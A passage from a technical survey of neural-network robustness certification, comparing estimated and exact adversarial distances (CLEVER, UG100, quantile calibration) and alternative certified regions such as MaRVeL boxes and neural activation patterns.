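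Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if its user knows what is masking the gradients and can remove it. The reply shows how to do this for known transformations, but his objection to treating the score as a lower bound still holds. CLEVER's results on Inception-v3 support this objection, since up to a quarter of the scores were above a known adversarial distance. The score is at best a rough way to compare networks.

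### Sampling the curvature

*On Extensions of CLEVER* also introduces a second-order score for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the curvature formula from the previous section. Instead of proving a value for the curvature limit M, Weng and colleagues measure the curvature at random inputs and fit an extreme value distribution to the batch maxima, as they do for slopes. (The printed theorem measures the gradient in the wrong norm, but the proof uses the dual norm, and the two coincide in L2, the only norm they tested.)

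On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was larger than the original for 82% of images when the target was the second most likely class, but for only 24% when the target was a random class. Both scores averaged roughly a seventh to a quarter of the Carlini-Wagner distance. The second-order score has the same weakness as the original, since M is too small if the samples miss the most strongly curved region. It is also unsuitable for ReLU networks, whose curvature is zero at almost every input.

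### Recent alternatives

*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret et al., 2025) replaces uniform sampling with a search that divides the input region into boxes and scores each one. A box's score rises with the steepest slope found there, the variation among its slopes, and how rarely it has been sampled. The search samples next from the highest-scoring box and occasionally splits that box in half. Within a minute, this method could handle networks with 704 neurons, while LipMIP reached 192. But the largest sampled slope is still a lower bound on L, so dividing by it may give too large a radius.

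If a network has second derivatives, an optimiser can search for the point where the gradient is largest. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, used this approach to check the Lipschitz constants of common activation functions, and confirmed that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, not 1 as given in earlier work. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region, so the second derivatives there are zero and give the optimiser no search direction.

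Other researchers prove upper limits on L instead of sampling gradients. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes such limits for a chosen input region, so F(x)/L is again a certificate. In tests on an ordinary network and one trained to have small gradients, the limits were consistent with how often each network failed under adversarial changes of the same size.

CLEVER itself is still used for comparison. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) applies it to four image classifiers, including the transformer ViT-B-16, with 100 samples per image and R = 0.1. This is about a five-thousandth of the original number of samples, and the choice of R limits scores to at most 0.1, however robust the network is.

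In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a score for large models that take both images and text, rather than an estimate of the radius. They argue that CLEVER is unreliable for models that generate text because it relies on class margins. Their score, Structural Gradient Alignment, uses one gradient per image and measures how well the places where the gradient changes sharply match the edges in the image. It is based on the idea that robust models respond to stable structure, while less robust ones respond to scattered details.

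With ten images per model, the score took 104 seconds to rank five large vision-language models and 18 seconds to rank 14 image classifiers, compared with four minutes for CLEVER on the classifiers. In a test of 38 models, compared only within groups of similar ones, its rankings agreed with those from attacks on about 84% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues present the score as a first screening step before attacks or formal certification. It doesn't give a distance, so it cannot show how large a change any particular image can withstand.

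Work on language models also uses small samples of slopes, though not to certify robust radii. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates Lipschitz constants from 100 or 1,000 pairs of inputs, because checking every pair is infeasible. Its method resembles the pairwise one that did badly in Weng and colleagues' tests. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses gradients at particular points to compare the smoothness of heavily compressed language models, and notes that the result is not strictly a Lipschitz constant.

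## How close estimated radii come to exact ones

On a small enough network, a complete verifier can compute d* exactly, which makes it possible to measure an estimate's error. The previous section reported such a check for CLEVER's slopes. The comparisons below check attack distances, which are never smaller than d*, so any error is an overestimate.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack on ten digits

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a fully connected MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons, which classified 97% of images correctly. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten test images towards each of the nine wrong digits, for 90 runs per setting. Starting from the distance each attack found, they used Reluplex, an early complete verifier, to bisect until the upper and lower limits on the smallest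 adversarial distance were less than 0.001 apart. They repeated this on a second copy of the network with adversarial training.

Many of the bisections ran out of time. These are the averages over those that finished:

| Training | Norm | Finished | Attack distance | Exact distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
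| Adversarial | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six runs are too few to support the 34.9% figure. In L∞, the nearest adversarial example was about 12% closer than the one the attack found on both networks, but in many individual runs it was 30% or 40% closer. A 40% reduction means the attack's distance was 1.67 times the exact one.

The attack overestimated distances because gradient descent got stuck in a local minimum. In the worst cases, its early steps led away from the nearest adversarial example. It converged to that example when Carlini and colleagues started it with a small step in that direction, but small random steps didn't help much. The errors also clustered by image. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's, depending on the target. Attacking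 the same image towards more targets is therefore a poor way to average out the error.

The study also tested whether adversarial training makes a network more robust or only teaches it to defeat the attack used in training, which would raise the attack distances but not d*. On the 35 L∞ runs that finished for both the original and the adversarially trained network, the average exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average attack distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack distances gave an almost correct estimate of the improvement because they were too large by a similar percentage on both networks. However, the exact distance fell in seven of the 35 runs, by 12.8% on average.

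### UG100

Marro and Lombardi made the same comparison on a much larger scale and released the results as the UG100 dataset. They took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of these two sources, they trained three small architectures in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and adversarial training with an extra loss and pruning that make a network easier to verify. The 18 networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters.

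On every image they ran seven heuristic attacks in L∞ and kept the closest adversarial example found. The seven were PGD, the closely related Basic Iterative Method (BIM), the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool, the one-step FGSM, random noise, and the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified input and moves along the boundary towards the original. The exact distances came from MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. To save time, it searched only slightly beyond the distance the attacks had found, and its main run on each image was limited to two hours.

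After discarding images on which the solver crashed, Marro and Lombardi had 2,241 images for MNIST and 2,269 for CIFAR-10. With "strong" attack settings, which took them about three months to tune by hand, the mean attack distance exceeded the mean exact distance by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the nine networks. With faster "balanced" settings, the differences were 4.65% and 2.04%. No attack distance was below the exact one, which would have meant that the solver had missed a closer example.

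The table gives the excess for each network with the strong settings. The percentage in brackets is the share of images for which the solver reached the exact answer.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial, easier to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.5% (95%) | 2.5% (100%) | 2.1% (82%) |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.4% (75%) | 4.3% (86%) | 4.8% (76%) |
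| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.5% (86%) | 8.8% (97%) | 4.8% (96%) |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.6% (81%) | 4.4% (83%) | 0.3% (93%) |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.4% (56%) | 3.2% (59%) | 1.4% (82%) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.1% (100%) | 3.1% (100%) | 2.4% (100%) |

On all six architectures, the estimated radii exceeded the exact ones by more after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The largest network had some of the smallest errors, so size was not the deciding factor, though all 18 networks are tiny by current standards.

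The attack distance differed from the exact distance by less than 1/255, one brightness step, for 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. This threshold is lenient when the exact distance is small. At an exact distance of 2/255, an attack could be off by almost half and still meet it.

The networks were also poor classifiers. On CIFAR-10 they labelled between 32% and 56% of unaltered images correctly, so for many images the distance is from an input the network already mislabels to the nearest input it labels differently. These distances are a valid test of the attacks, but weak evidence of how robust a useful classifier would be.

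The work on the cluster, which included computing the exact distances, the strong attacks and all the test runs, used about 45,000 core-hours, or about ten months on a six-core computer. The balanced attacks took about eight hours on a six-core desktop with a modest graphics card.

### Single attacks and the pool

No single attack came close to the pool. These are the average excesses with the strong settings:

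| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| BIM | 11% | 20% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 19% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| FGSM | 44% | 32% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| All seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

An attack that does badly on its own can still improve the pool. On MNIST, dropping Brendel-Bethge raised the pool's excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than dropping any other attack did, although PGD and BIM were each much more accurate alone. Brendel-Bethge evidently found close examples on images where the others did not. PGD and BIM are so similar that either could replace the other with little loss of accuracy.

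DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10, but Cinà and colleagues ranked it among the worst on larger networks. This may be because DeepFool relies on a linear approximation, which is less accurate near kinks in the network's function, and a shallow network with few neurons has fewer kinks. If so, results on UG100 are a poor guide to choosing an attack for a large network.

More computation did not always help. On CIFAR-10, Brendel-Bethge had an average excess of 509% with 5,000 steps, compared with 51% with 200. The longer runs used a learning rate a hundred times smaller, so they may have stopped well before reaching the nearest adversarial example. The smaller learning rate may also explain why the faster settings gave the slightly better pool on CIFAR-10.

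### Correcting a predictable error

A correction like the division by 1.1 described earlier works only if the error is predictable. Marro and Lombardi tested this by fitting a straight line,

d* ≈ β₁·a + β₀,

where a is the attack distance. If every attack distance were exactly 4% too large, the fit would give β₁ = 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96 and β₀ = 0, and the corrected distances would be exact.

R² measures the fit as the share of the variance in d* that the line accounts for. The pool's average R² was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, and the lowest value for any network was 0.981. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is a tenth of the standard deviation of d* (the square root of 0.01).

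Estimated distances can have a high R² and still be far from the exact ones. Random noise on CIFAR-10 found adversarial examples 13 times as far away as the nearest one, yet its R² was 0.91. Images farther from the decision boundary need both more noise and a larger attack, so even a crude method can rank them fairly well.

The fitted line runs through the middle of the data, so the corrected distance is still larger than d* for many images, which is a drawback in a safety measure. Marro and Lombardi therefore also tried quantile regression for use in Counter-Attack, their inference-time defence. Quantile regression fits a line with a chosen share of the data below it. For the 1% quantile, an image's loss is 0.01 times the distance between its d* and the line if d* is above the line, and 0.99 times that distance if d* is below it. Minimising the total loss lowers the line until the corrected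 distance is too large for only about 1% of images.

They calibrated the line on four-fifths of the images and tested it on the rest, rotating which fifth they held out. In 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack settings, the 1% line was too high for 0.9% to 1.3% of the test images. In the remaining combination it was too high for 4.1%, and the rate varied widely between the five parts.

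This is a good result, but the calibration needs exact distances for the network in question. If a solver can compute these for a sample of images, the fitted line can be used to estimate the rest with little computation. For a network too large for any solver, the line would have to be fitted on a smaller network, and it might not transfer well, since the excess varied from 0.3% to 8.8% even among these 18 networks. Marro and Lombardi also warn that their results may not hold for other data or other defences.

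### The images that the solver did not finish

All the UG100 averages exclude images for which MIPVerify did not prove that it had found the nearest adversarial example. On average, these were 11.95% of the MNIST images and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 images, but the share reached 44% on one CIFAR-10 network.

The missing images are by definition harder for the solver. It is not known whether they are also harder for the attacks, but if they are, the results could change considerably. On the CIFAR-10 network with 44% of its images missing, the excess was 1.4% on the finished images. If it were 20% on the missing ones, and their distances were similar, the overall excess would be about 9.5%.

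There is some evidence that the images the verifier did not finish differ from those it did. In the study by Carlini and colleagues, the L∞ attack distance on the ordinary network averaged 0.042 for the 38 finished runs and 0.063 for all 90, which implies an average of about 0.078 for the 52 unfinished ones. This fits the earlier explanation that a larger ball leaves more neurons undecided. But ball size cannot be the only factor, because the verifier finished far more runs on the adversarially trained network, where the distances were larger. Carlini and colleagues counted the neurons that switched between each image and its adversarial example, but found no significant difference between the two networks and did not explain why more runs finished on the adversarially trained one.

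In UG100, MIPVerify solved every image on the three CIFAR-10 C networks, so selection could not have affected their excess, which was between 2.1% and 3.1%. This is somewhat reassuring because it is only a little above the CIFAR-10 average and far below 20%, but these are the smallest networks in the set, with fewer than 2,000 parameters.

A better treatment would keep the unfinished images. A solver of this kind maintains a lower bound on d* while it searches, so each unfinished image still has a range that must contain d*. Reporting the excess over that lower bound would show the largest possible error, though not the actual error.

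### Robust accuracy when exact distances are out of reach

Larger networks have such ranges for nearly every input. Researchers usually report them as two accuracies at a fixed radius ε. The certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved the ball robust. The attacked accuracy is the share that survives every attack, as in Croce and Hein's tests. As Maleki and colleagues set out, the true robust accuracy lies between the two:

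certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

In the MNIST cascade described earlier, the fast verifier alone certified only 14% of the images, while the true robust accuracy was between 36% and 48%. The fast verifier's result alone would therefore make the network seem far less robust than it is.

Plotting the true robust accuracy at every radius gives the distribution of d* over the test inputs, sometimes called a robustness distribution. Certified radii give a curve below the true one, and attack distances give a curve above it. A small error in the distances usually changes the curve very little. If every attack distance were 4% too large, only inputs with d* between 0.096 and 0.1 would be wrongly counted as robust at ε = 0.1. The error in robust accuracy would be large only if many inputs fell in that range.

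Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both accuracies for seven-layer convolutional networks. They start with a "teacher", a network with ordinary adversarial training. A "student" with the same architecture then learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities on attacked images, while a second term in the loss rewards good lower bounds on the margin from interval arithmetic. The attack was AutoAttack and the verifier α,β-CROWN:

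| Dataset | Largest change (L∞) | Student, certified | Student, attacked | Gap (points) | Teacher, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02 | 98.97% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 | 33.16% |

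AutoAttack must have been nearly perfect on the students at these radii. On MNIST at 0.1, it missed adversarial examples for at most two images in 10,000. The gap is widest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where only about one image in 30 is undecided.

The verifier failed to certify the teachers on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. If those images were typical, up to a quarter of all images could still be certifiable. But the teacher's 72.41% on CIFAR-10 is based on AutoAttack alone. That figure may well be accurate, given how well AutoAttack did on the student, but the training that made the student's margins easy to bound may also have made the student easier to attack thoroughly.

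The gap also affects which network looks best. Melis and colleagues retrained De Palma's method, which matches the teacher's internal features, in their own setup. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's method had higher attacked accuracy than theirs (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). The true robust accuracy is therefore between 59.80% and 69.97% for De Palma's network and between 65.20% and 68.38% for theirs. The first range contains the second, so we can tell from these figures which network is easier to certify, but not which is more robust.

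Attacks do not always come this close to exact results. Tjeng and colleagues report that their complete verifier found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack for every robust training method and architecture they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attack pools have improved since, but only a complete verifier can show how many examples a pool has missed.

### Density as a stand-in for distance

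For networks that are too large to verify, sampling can instead estimate the adversarial density of a ball, which is the share of inputs in it that the network misclassifies. Baluta and colleagues built a tool for this called PROVERO, which needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients or weights. Given a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if the density is at most θ, and "no" with probability at least 1 − δ if it is above θ + η. If the density is between θ and θ + η, either answer is allowed.

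Estimating the density directly would take about 12·ln(1/δ)/η² samples, or 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO takes fewer because it first runs easier tests, such as whether the density is far above the threshold, and stops as soon as one is conclusive. On the MNIST networks, with a threshold of 0.0001, it averaged about 80,000 samples per image.

Repeating the test at different radii gives the largest radius at which PROVERO returns "yes", which Baluta and colleagues call the adversarial hardness. They set the threshold and the tolerance to 0.001 each, so a "yes" means, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.2% of the ball is misclassified.

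One study compared its hardness measure with attack distances on 33 MNIST networks and five large ImageNet networks, using 25 images for each. The average correlation was 0.86 with PGD in L∞ and 0.84 with the Carlini-Wagner attack in L2. On the five ImageNet networks, where an alternative to verification is most needed, the averages were only 0.72 and 0.65. The lowest correlation was 0.39, for the Carlini-Wagner attack on a large MNIST network trained for certification. A correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an R² of 0.74, well below the 0.99 in UG100. These correlations are also with attack distances rather than exact radii, and attack distances contain errors.

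A strong correlation also doesn't mean that the hardness is close to d*. On the one-input network at x = 0.5, the misclassified share of a ball of radius r is (r − 0.75)/(2r). This reaches 0.001 at r = 0.7515, so the hardness and d* nearly coincide. We can then add 783 inputs that have no effect on the margin and measure distance in L2, as in the earlier test of CLEVER. The boundary distance is still 0.75, but the misclassified share doesn't reach 0.001 until the radius is about 6.8, so the hardness is about nine times d*.

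Baluta and colleagues caution against confusing the two. They recommend the hardness for comparing networks because it doesn't depend on any particular attack. They also point out that some defences average a network's answers over random noise, where density matters more than the nearest adversarial example. A low density is also useful if the changes to an input are random, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who needs to find only one misclassified input.

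### From the average to the worst input

An average excess of 4% limits how common large errors can be, because no attack distance is below d* and so errors cannot cancel out. Suppose the average exact distance is 0.1 and the average excess is 0.004. At most one image in ten can then have an excess of 0.04 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.004 even if every other distance were exact. By the same argument, at most one in 100 can have an excess of 0.4 or more, which is four times the average exact distance. A few images can therefore still have very large errors, and the average doesn't show how large the error is for a particular image.

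The largest overestimate in a sample is more informative than the average. If the exact distances are known for 2,000 images on a network, then with 95% confidence, at most 0.15% of images drawn in the same way, and on which the solver could also finish, have a larger overestimate than the largest one observed. This bound does not cover images that an attacker has selected because the estimate fails on them, or networks that mask their gradients, where a whole pool of gradient attacks can fail at once.

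Even a rare error matters when certifying a single region. The 1% line from quantile regression would overestimate the radius for about 100 of 10,000 test images, and the attack distances alone are not enough to identify which 100.

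## Regions described by boxes and by active neurons

A ball can leave out much of a robust region, because the nearest adversarial example limits its radius in every direction. It can leave out more as the number of inputs grows. If the running example, F(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) at x = 0.5, again has 783 extra inputs that don't affect the margin, a robust L∞ ball keeps them all within 0.75 of their reference values, even though they could take any value. Researchers have also tried boxes with a separate width for each input, and regions defined by which neurons are on or off.

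### Boxes with a separate width for each input

A box lets each coordinate i of the input vary between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i, with the reference value somewhere in between. An L∞ ball is the special case in which every limit is equally far from the reference value. A search for the largest robust ball has to find only its radius, while a search for a box around an MNIST image has to find 2 × 784 = 1,568 limits.

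A robust box is maximal if moving any side outwards would include an adversarial example. An input usually has many maximal boxes, because widening one side may leave less room for another, so a search also needs a measure of size, such as the total width over all coordinates.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, present MaRVeL, a 2023 system that starts with a box containing only the reference input and repeats these steps:

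1. A fast incomplete verifier eliminates rival classes that cannot win anywhere in the box.
2. For each remaining class, a solver using Tjeng and colleagues' exact encoding finds the lowest margin in the box and the inputs where it occurs, called the weakest points.
3. If the box is robust, MaRVeL averages the margin's gradients at the weakest points, giving more weight to lower margins, and uses the result to move each side a small step.
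4. If the box contains an adversarial example, MaRVeL goes back to the last robust box and freezes every side that would have to move outwards to include that example.

MaRVeL also freezes any side that reaches the limit of valid inputs. It stops when every side is frozen or the box is growing too slowly.

The step in each coordinate combines outward growth with a shift away from the boundary. If g_i is the averaged slope in coordinate i, the upper limit moves in proportion to 1 + λ·g_i and the lower limit in proportion to −1 + λ·g_i, where λ is a weight. In the running example, the weakest point is the right end of the box, where the slope is −1 at first. With λ = 0.99, the right end moves 0.01 for every 1.99 the left end moves, so the box grows almost entirely to the left. If valid inputs range from −2 to 2, the left end soon stops at −2. Growth then slows, so MaRVeL lowers λ, and the right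 end advances to just short of 1.25. The final box is about 3.25 long, compared with 1.5 for the largest robust ball.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen first tested MaRVeL on a two-dimensional dataset, where a grid search could find the best possible box. Over 100 inputs, MaRVeL's boxes had 93% of the best boxes' average width. Two earlier methods reached at most 26%, partly because they used an incomplete verifier whose loose bounds stopped the boxes well before the boundary.

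On larger datasets, they ran each method on 50 inputs per network. These are some of the average widths:

| Network | MaRVeL | Better earlier method | Largest ball, exact encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, 100 neurons | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, 100 neurons | 0.196 | 0.027 | 0.073 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 500 neurons | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10, 800 neurons | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.015 |

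Across seven fully connected networks, MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those of the earlier methods. Much of this gain came from MaRVeL's better verifier rather than its search, since the largest balls this verifier could certify were 3.3 times as wide as those certified by the earlier methods' verifier. Across all 12 networks, including five convolutional ones, MaRVeL's boxes were 2.6 times as wide as the largest balls its verifier could certify.

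A box can have a large average width even when one side is very close to the input. In one two-dimensional example, the reference input was (0.075, 0.93), and MaRVeL's box ran from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first coordinate and from 0.649 to 1 in the second. The right side is 0.80 from the input, but the left side is only 0.01 from it. An attacker who lowers the first coordinate by 0.02 leaves the box, and the certificate no longer applies. A box therefore can't replace the boundary distance when an attacker can choose the direction.

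MaRVeL uses a verifier throughout. It uses gradients only to propose the next box, and it returns a box only if the verifier has proved it robust, so it works only on networks that the verifier can handle. On the fully connected networks it took 34 minutes per input on average, about 20 times as long as the earlier methods. To save time, it encodes at most 200 neurons per layer exactly and limits each run of the solver to 100 seconds. According to Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, these shortcuts can make the boxes smaller but cannot make MaRVeL return a box that isn't robust.

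The boxes are also not guaranteed to be maximal. The proof of maximality assumes that MaRVeL freezes as few sides as possible after each failure, but the actual system freezes every side involved. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen chose this rule because adversarial examples tend to cluster, so freezing fewer sides leads to many more failures. With a one-hour limit, the less restrictive rules produced boxes at most 80% as wide as those from the chosen rule.

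### Activation patterns

The sides of a box must be parallel to the input axes, but the network's neurons can divide the input space in other directions. A neural activation pattern (NAP) marks each hidden neuron as on, off or free. An input matches the pattern if every neuron marked on is on and every neuron marked off is off. Free neurons may be in either state. The pattern's region is the set of inputs that match it, so defining the region requires neither a reference input nor a radius.

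A pattern with no free neurons describes a single linear region, or no inputs if its states cannot occur together. In a four-neuron example in *Learning Minimal NAP Specifications for Neural Network Verification* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), only 11 of the 16 such patterns describe a linear region. A pattern with free neurons can join several linear regions, and the combined region may not be convex. Croce and colleagues' single-region certificates were so small because the neuron closest to switching limited the whole ball. If that neuron is free, it no longer limits the region.

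In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) learn one pattern of neuron states for each class from its training inputs. They mark a neuron as on if at least a fraction δ of the inputs turn it on, off if at least a fraction δ leave it off, and free otherwise. In their example, a network has six neurons and one class has ten training points. Eight of the points produce identical states, and the other two differ from them only in the second neuron. Setting δ = 1 therefore fixes every neuron except the second, while δ = 0.8 fixes all six.

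In the running example, suppose that the training data for the correct class lie in the interval (0, 1]. They all turn the first neuron on and leave the second off, so the class pattern is (on, off). The region for this pattern is exactly (0, 1].

### Robustness with and without a ball

A class pattern can satisfy either of two robustness properties:

- **The pattern alone:** the network assigns the class to every input that matches the pattern, anywhere in the input space.
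- **The pattern intersected with a ball:** the network assigns the class to every input that matches the pattern and lies within a distance ε of a reference input.

The second property is weaker, but it can hold when the first fails or when the ball itself is not robust. In the running example, the ball of radius 1 runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and contains misclassified inputs above 1.25. The part of the ball that matches (on, off) runs from 0 to 1, which excludes those inputs, and is robust. This kind of certificate applies only to inputs that match the pattern, so a user has to check which neurons each new input turns on, which takes one forward pass.

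A pattern that matches no inputs, such as (off, on) in the running example, is trivially robust. A proof about a pattern is therefore useful only if real data match it.

Geng, Le and colleagues also test whether an input can match the patterns of two classes at once. If one pattern marks a neuron on and the other marks it off, no input can match both. Otherwise, a verifier has to check. On MNIST with δ = 1, for every pair of digits, they constructed an input that matched both patterns. With δ = 0.99, which fixes more neurons, they proved that no pair has such an input.

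### Why patterns cover unseen images

A certified ball around a training image covers other real images only if they are very close to it. Geng, Le and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set whose nearest training image is 0.53 away in L∞. That training image has an adversarial example only 0.2 away, so no robust ball around it can include the test image. Two slightly different 1s can be far apart in L∞ because a small shift in a stroke can turn a pixel from black to white.

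However, the two ones may still put most of the network's neurons in the same states, because training teaches the network to treat such images alike. Geng, Le and colleagues tested this on a fully connected MNIST network with 256 neurons per layer. For digit 1 they used Marabou, a complete verifier, to check each of the nine possible wrong answers, with a limit of ten minutes per check:

| Region | Proved impossible | Counterexample found | Timed out |
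|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| The same ball and the δ = 1 pattern | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The same ball and the δ = 0.99 pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The δ = 0.99 pattern alone | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The last row reports a proof for the entire input space. Of the 1,135 test images of ones, 959 (84%) match the δ = 0.99 pattern, so the proof covers them even though the researchers did not use them to learn the pattern. Certified balls around the training images covered none of the test images.

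Such a proof is possible because the pattern also makes verification easier. Most neurons may be on for some inputs and off for others, but the verifier never has to split on the ones the pattern fixes. For a neuron marked on, Marabou replaces the constraint y = max(0, t) with y = t and t ≥ 0, which are both linear.

Lowering δ improves provability but reduces coverage. With δ = 1, the pattern for digit 1 matches 1,124 of the test images, but it also matches counterexamples. With δ = 0.95 it matches only 456 test images, and with δ = 0.90 only 126. Coverage falls quickly because the vote treats each neuron separately. Even if 99% of the images agree on each neuron, an image that disagrees on one of the hundreds of neurons fails to match. The formal definition in the 2023 paper requires a fraction δ of the training images to match the whole pattern, but the voting algorithm does not guarantee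 this, and its inventors describe it as approximate.

For the other digits, the δ = 0.99 patterns matched between 71% and 82% of the test images, but the 2023 paper does not report proofs for these patterns alone. It does report proofs for patterns intersected with balls around seven images, each with a known adversarial example within 0.05. With δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven intersections robust at a radius of 0.05 and six of them at 0.3.

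On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, Marabou proved the intersection robust for three of seven images at a radius of 0.12 with δ = 0.90, and for none with δ = 0.99. These proofs ruled out only one wrong class per image. Lowering δ also shrinks the region, so some of the apparent gain may come from leaving out more inputs, including real images.

A proof over the entire input space also covers images that no person would recognise as a digit. Geng, Le and colleagues acknowledge that large balls contain such "garbage" images too. The certificate guarantees that the network classifies every image matching the pattern as a one, whether or not the image shows a one.

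### Coarsening and minimal patterns

Coarsening a pattern means freeing one of its fixed neurons. Every input that matched before still matches, so the region either grows or stays the same. Any adversarial example in the original region is also in the new one, so coarsening can make a robust pattern non-robust, but never the reverse. It also gives the verifier another neuron that may be undecided, so the proof may take longer.

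In the running example, freeing the first neuron of (on, off) gives (free, off), which matches every x up to 1. The margin is at least 1 throughout this region, so it is robust. Freeing the second neuron as well adds x = 2 to the region, where the margin is −3. A robust pattern is minimal if no coarser pattern is robust, so (free, off) is minimal.

If valid inputs range from −2 to 2, the regions compare as follows:

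| Region | Inputs | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern (on, off) | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Ball of radius 0.75 | −0.25 to 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Pattern (free, off) | −2 to 1 | 3 |
| MaRVeL's box | −2 to 1.25 | 3.25 |

The minimal pattern is twice as long as the ball but does not contain it. It misses the inputs between 1 and 1.25 because its edge has to lie where a fixed neuron switches, not where the network's answer changes. On the left, it covers inputs that no robust ball around a training input reaches. The largest of these balls, around the training inputs closest to 0, extend only to about −1.25.

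A network can have several minimal patterns, and they need not fix the same number of neurons. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and three neurons, A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), B = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and C = ReLU(x₂ − 1). The margin is 1.5 − A, because B and C add equally to both classes' scores. All three neurons are off for data near (0, 0). Fixing A alone is enough for robustness, because the margin is then always 1.5. Fixing B and C together is also enough, because x₁ + x₂ is then at most 2 and the margin is at least 0.5. Neither B nor C is enough alone, so {A} and {B, C} are both minimal, although one fixes twice as many neurons. Their regions overlap, but neither contains the other. The point (1, 1) matches only the pattern that fixes B and C, while (3, −3) matches only the one that fixes A.

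### Coarsen and StochCoarsen

The pattern that fixes the fewest neurons is hard to find. Geng, Wang and colleagues describe an exhaustive search, Refine, which tries every pattern with one fixed neuron, then every pattern with two, and so on until the verifier accepts one. In the worst case, this takes about 2^|N| calls to the verifier, where |N| is the number of neurons.

Coarsen is much faster because it only needs to find a minimal pattern, and any one will do. It starts from the class pattern learned by voting and checks that this pattern is robust. It then goes through the neurons one at a time, sets each to free, and calls the verifier. If the new pattern is robust, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, Coarsen restores the neuron's previous state. On the running example, it verifies (on, off), then accepts (free, off), and finally rejects (free, free).

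One pass is enough, because if freeing a neuron fails at one point in the search, it would also fail later, when the pattern is coarser. Coarsen needs at most one call per neuron, plus the initial check. The order in which it tries the neurons can affect the result. In the example with two inputs, starting with A leads to the pattern that fixes B and C, while starting with B leads to the one that fixes A. The formal problem in the 2024 paper is to find the pattern with the fewest fixed neurons, but Coarsen guarantees only that no more neurons can be freed.

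Even that guarantee holds only if every call finishes. Geng, Wang and colleagues limit each call to five minutes and leave the neuron fixed if the call times out. The resulting pattern is still certified, but it may not be minimal.

StochCoarsen makes fewer verifier calls by freeing random groups of neurons together. If the verifier accepts the result, the whole group stays free; otherwise, the search tries another group. Geng, Wang and colleagues put the number of calls at O(s log |N|), where s is the number of neurons fixed in a minimal pattern.

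This figure can be derived by assuming that each attempt keeps every fixed neuron with probability e^(−1/s) and frees the rest. The s neurons of a given minimal pattern then all stay fixed with probability 1/e, or about 37%, so at least that share of attempts succeed. Each success frees about 1/s of the remaining unnecessary neurons, so removing nearly all of them takes about s·ln|N| successes, or e·s·ln|N| attempts.

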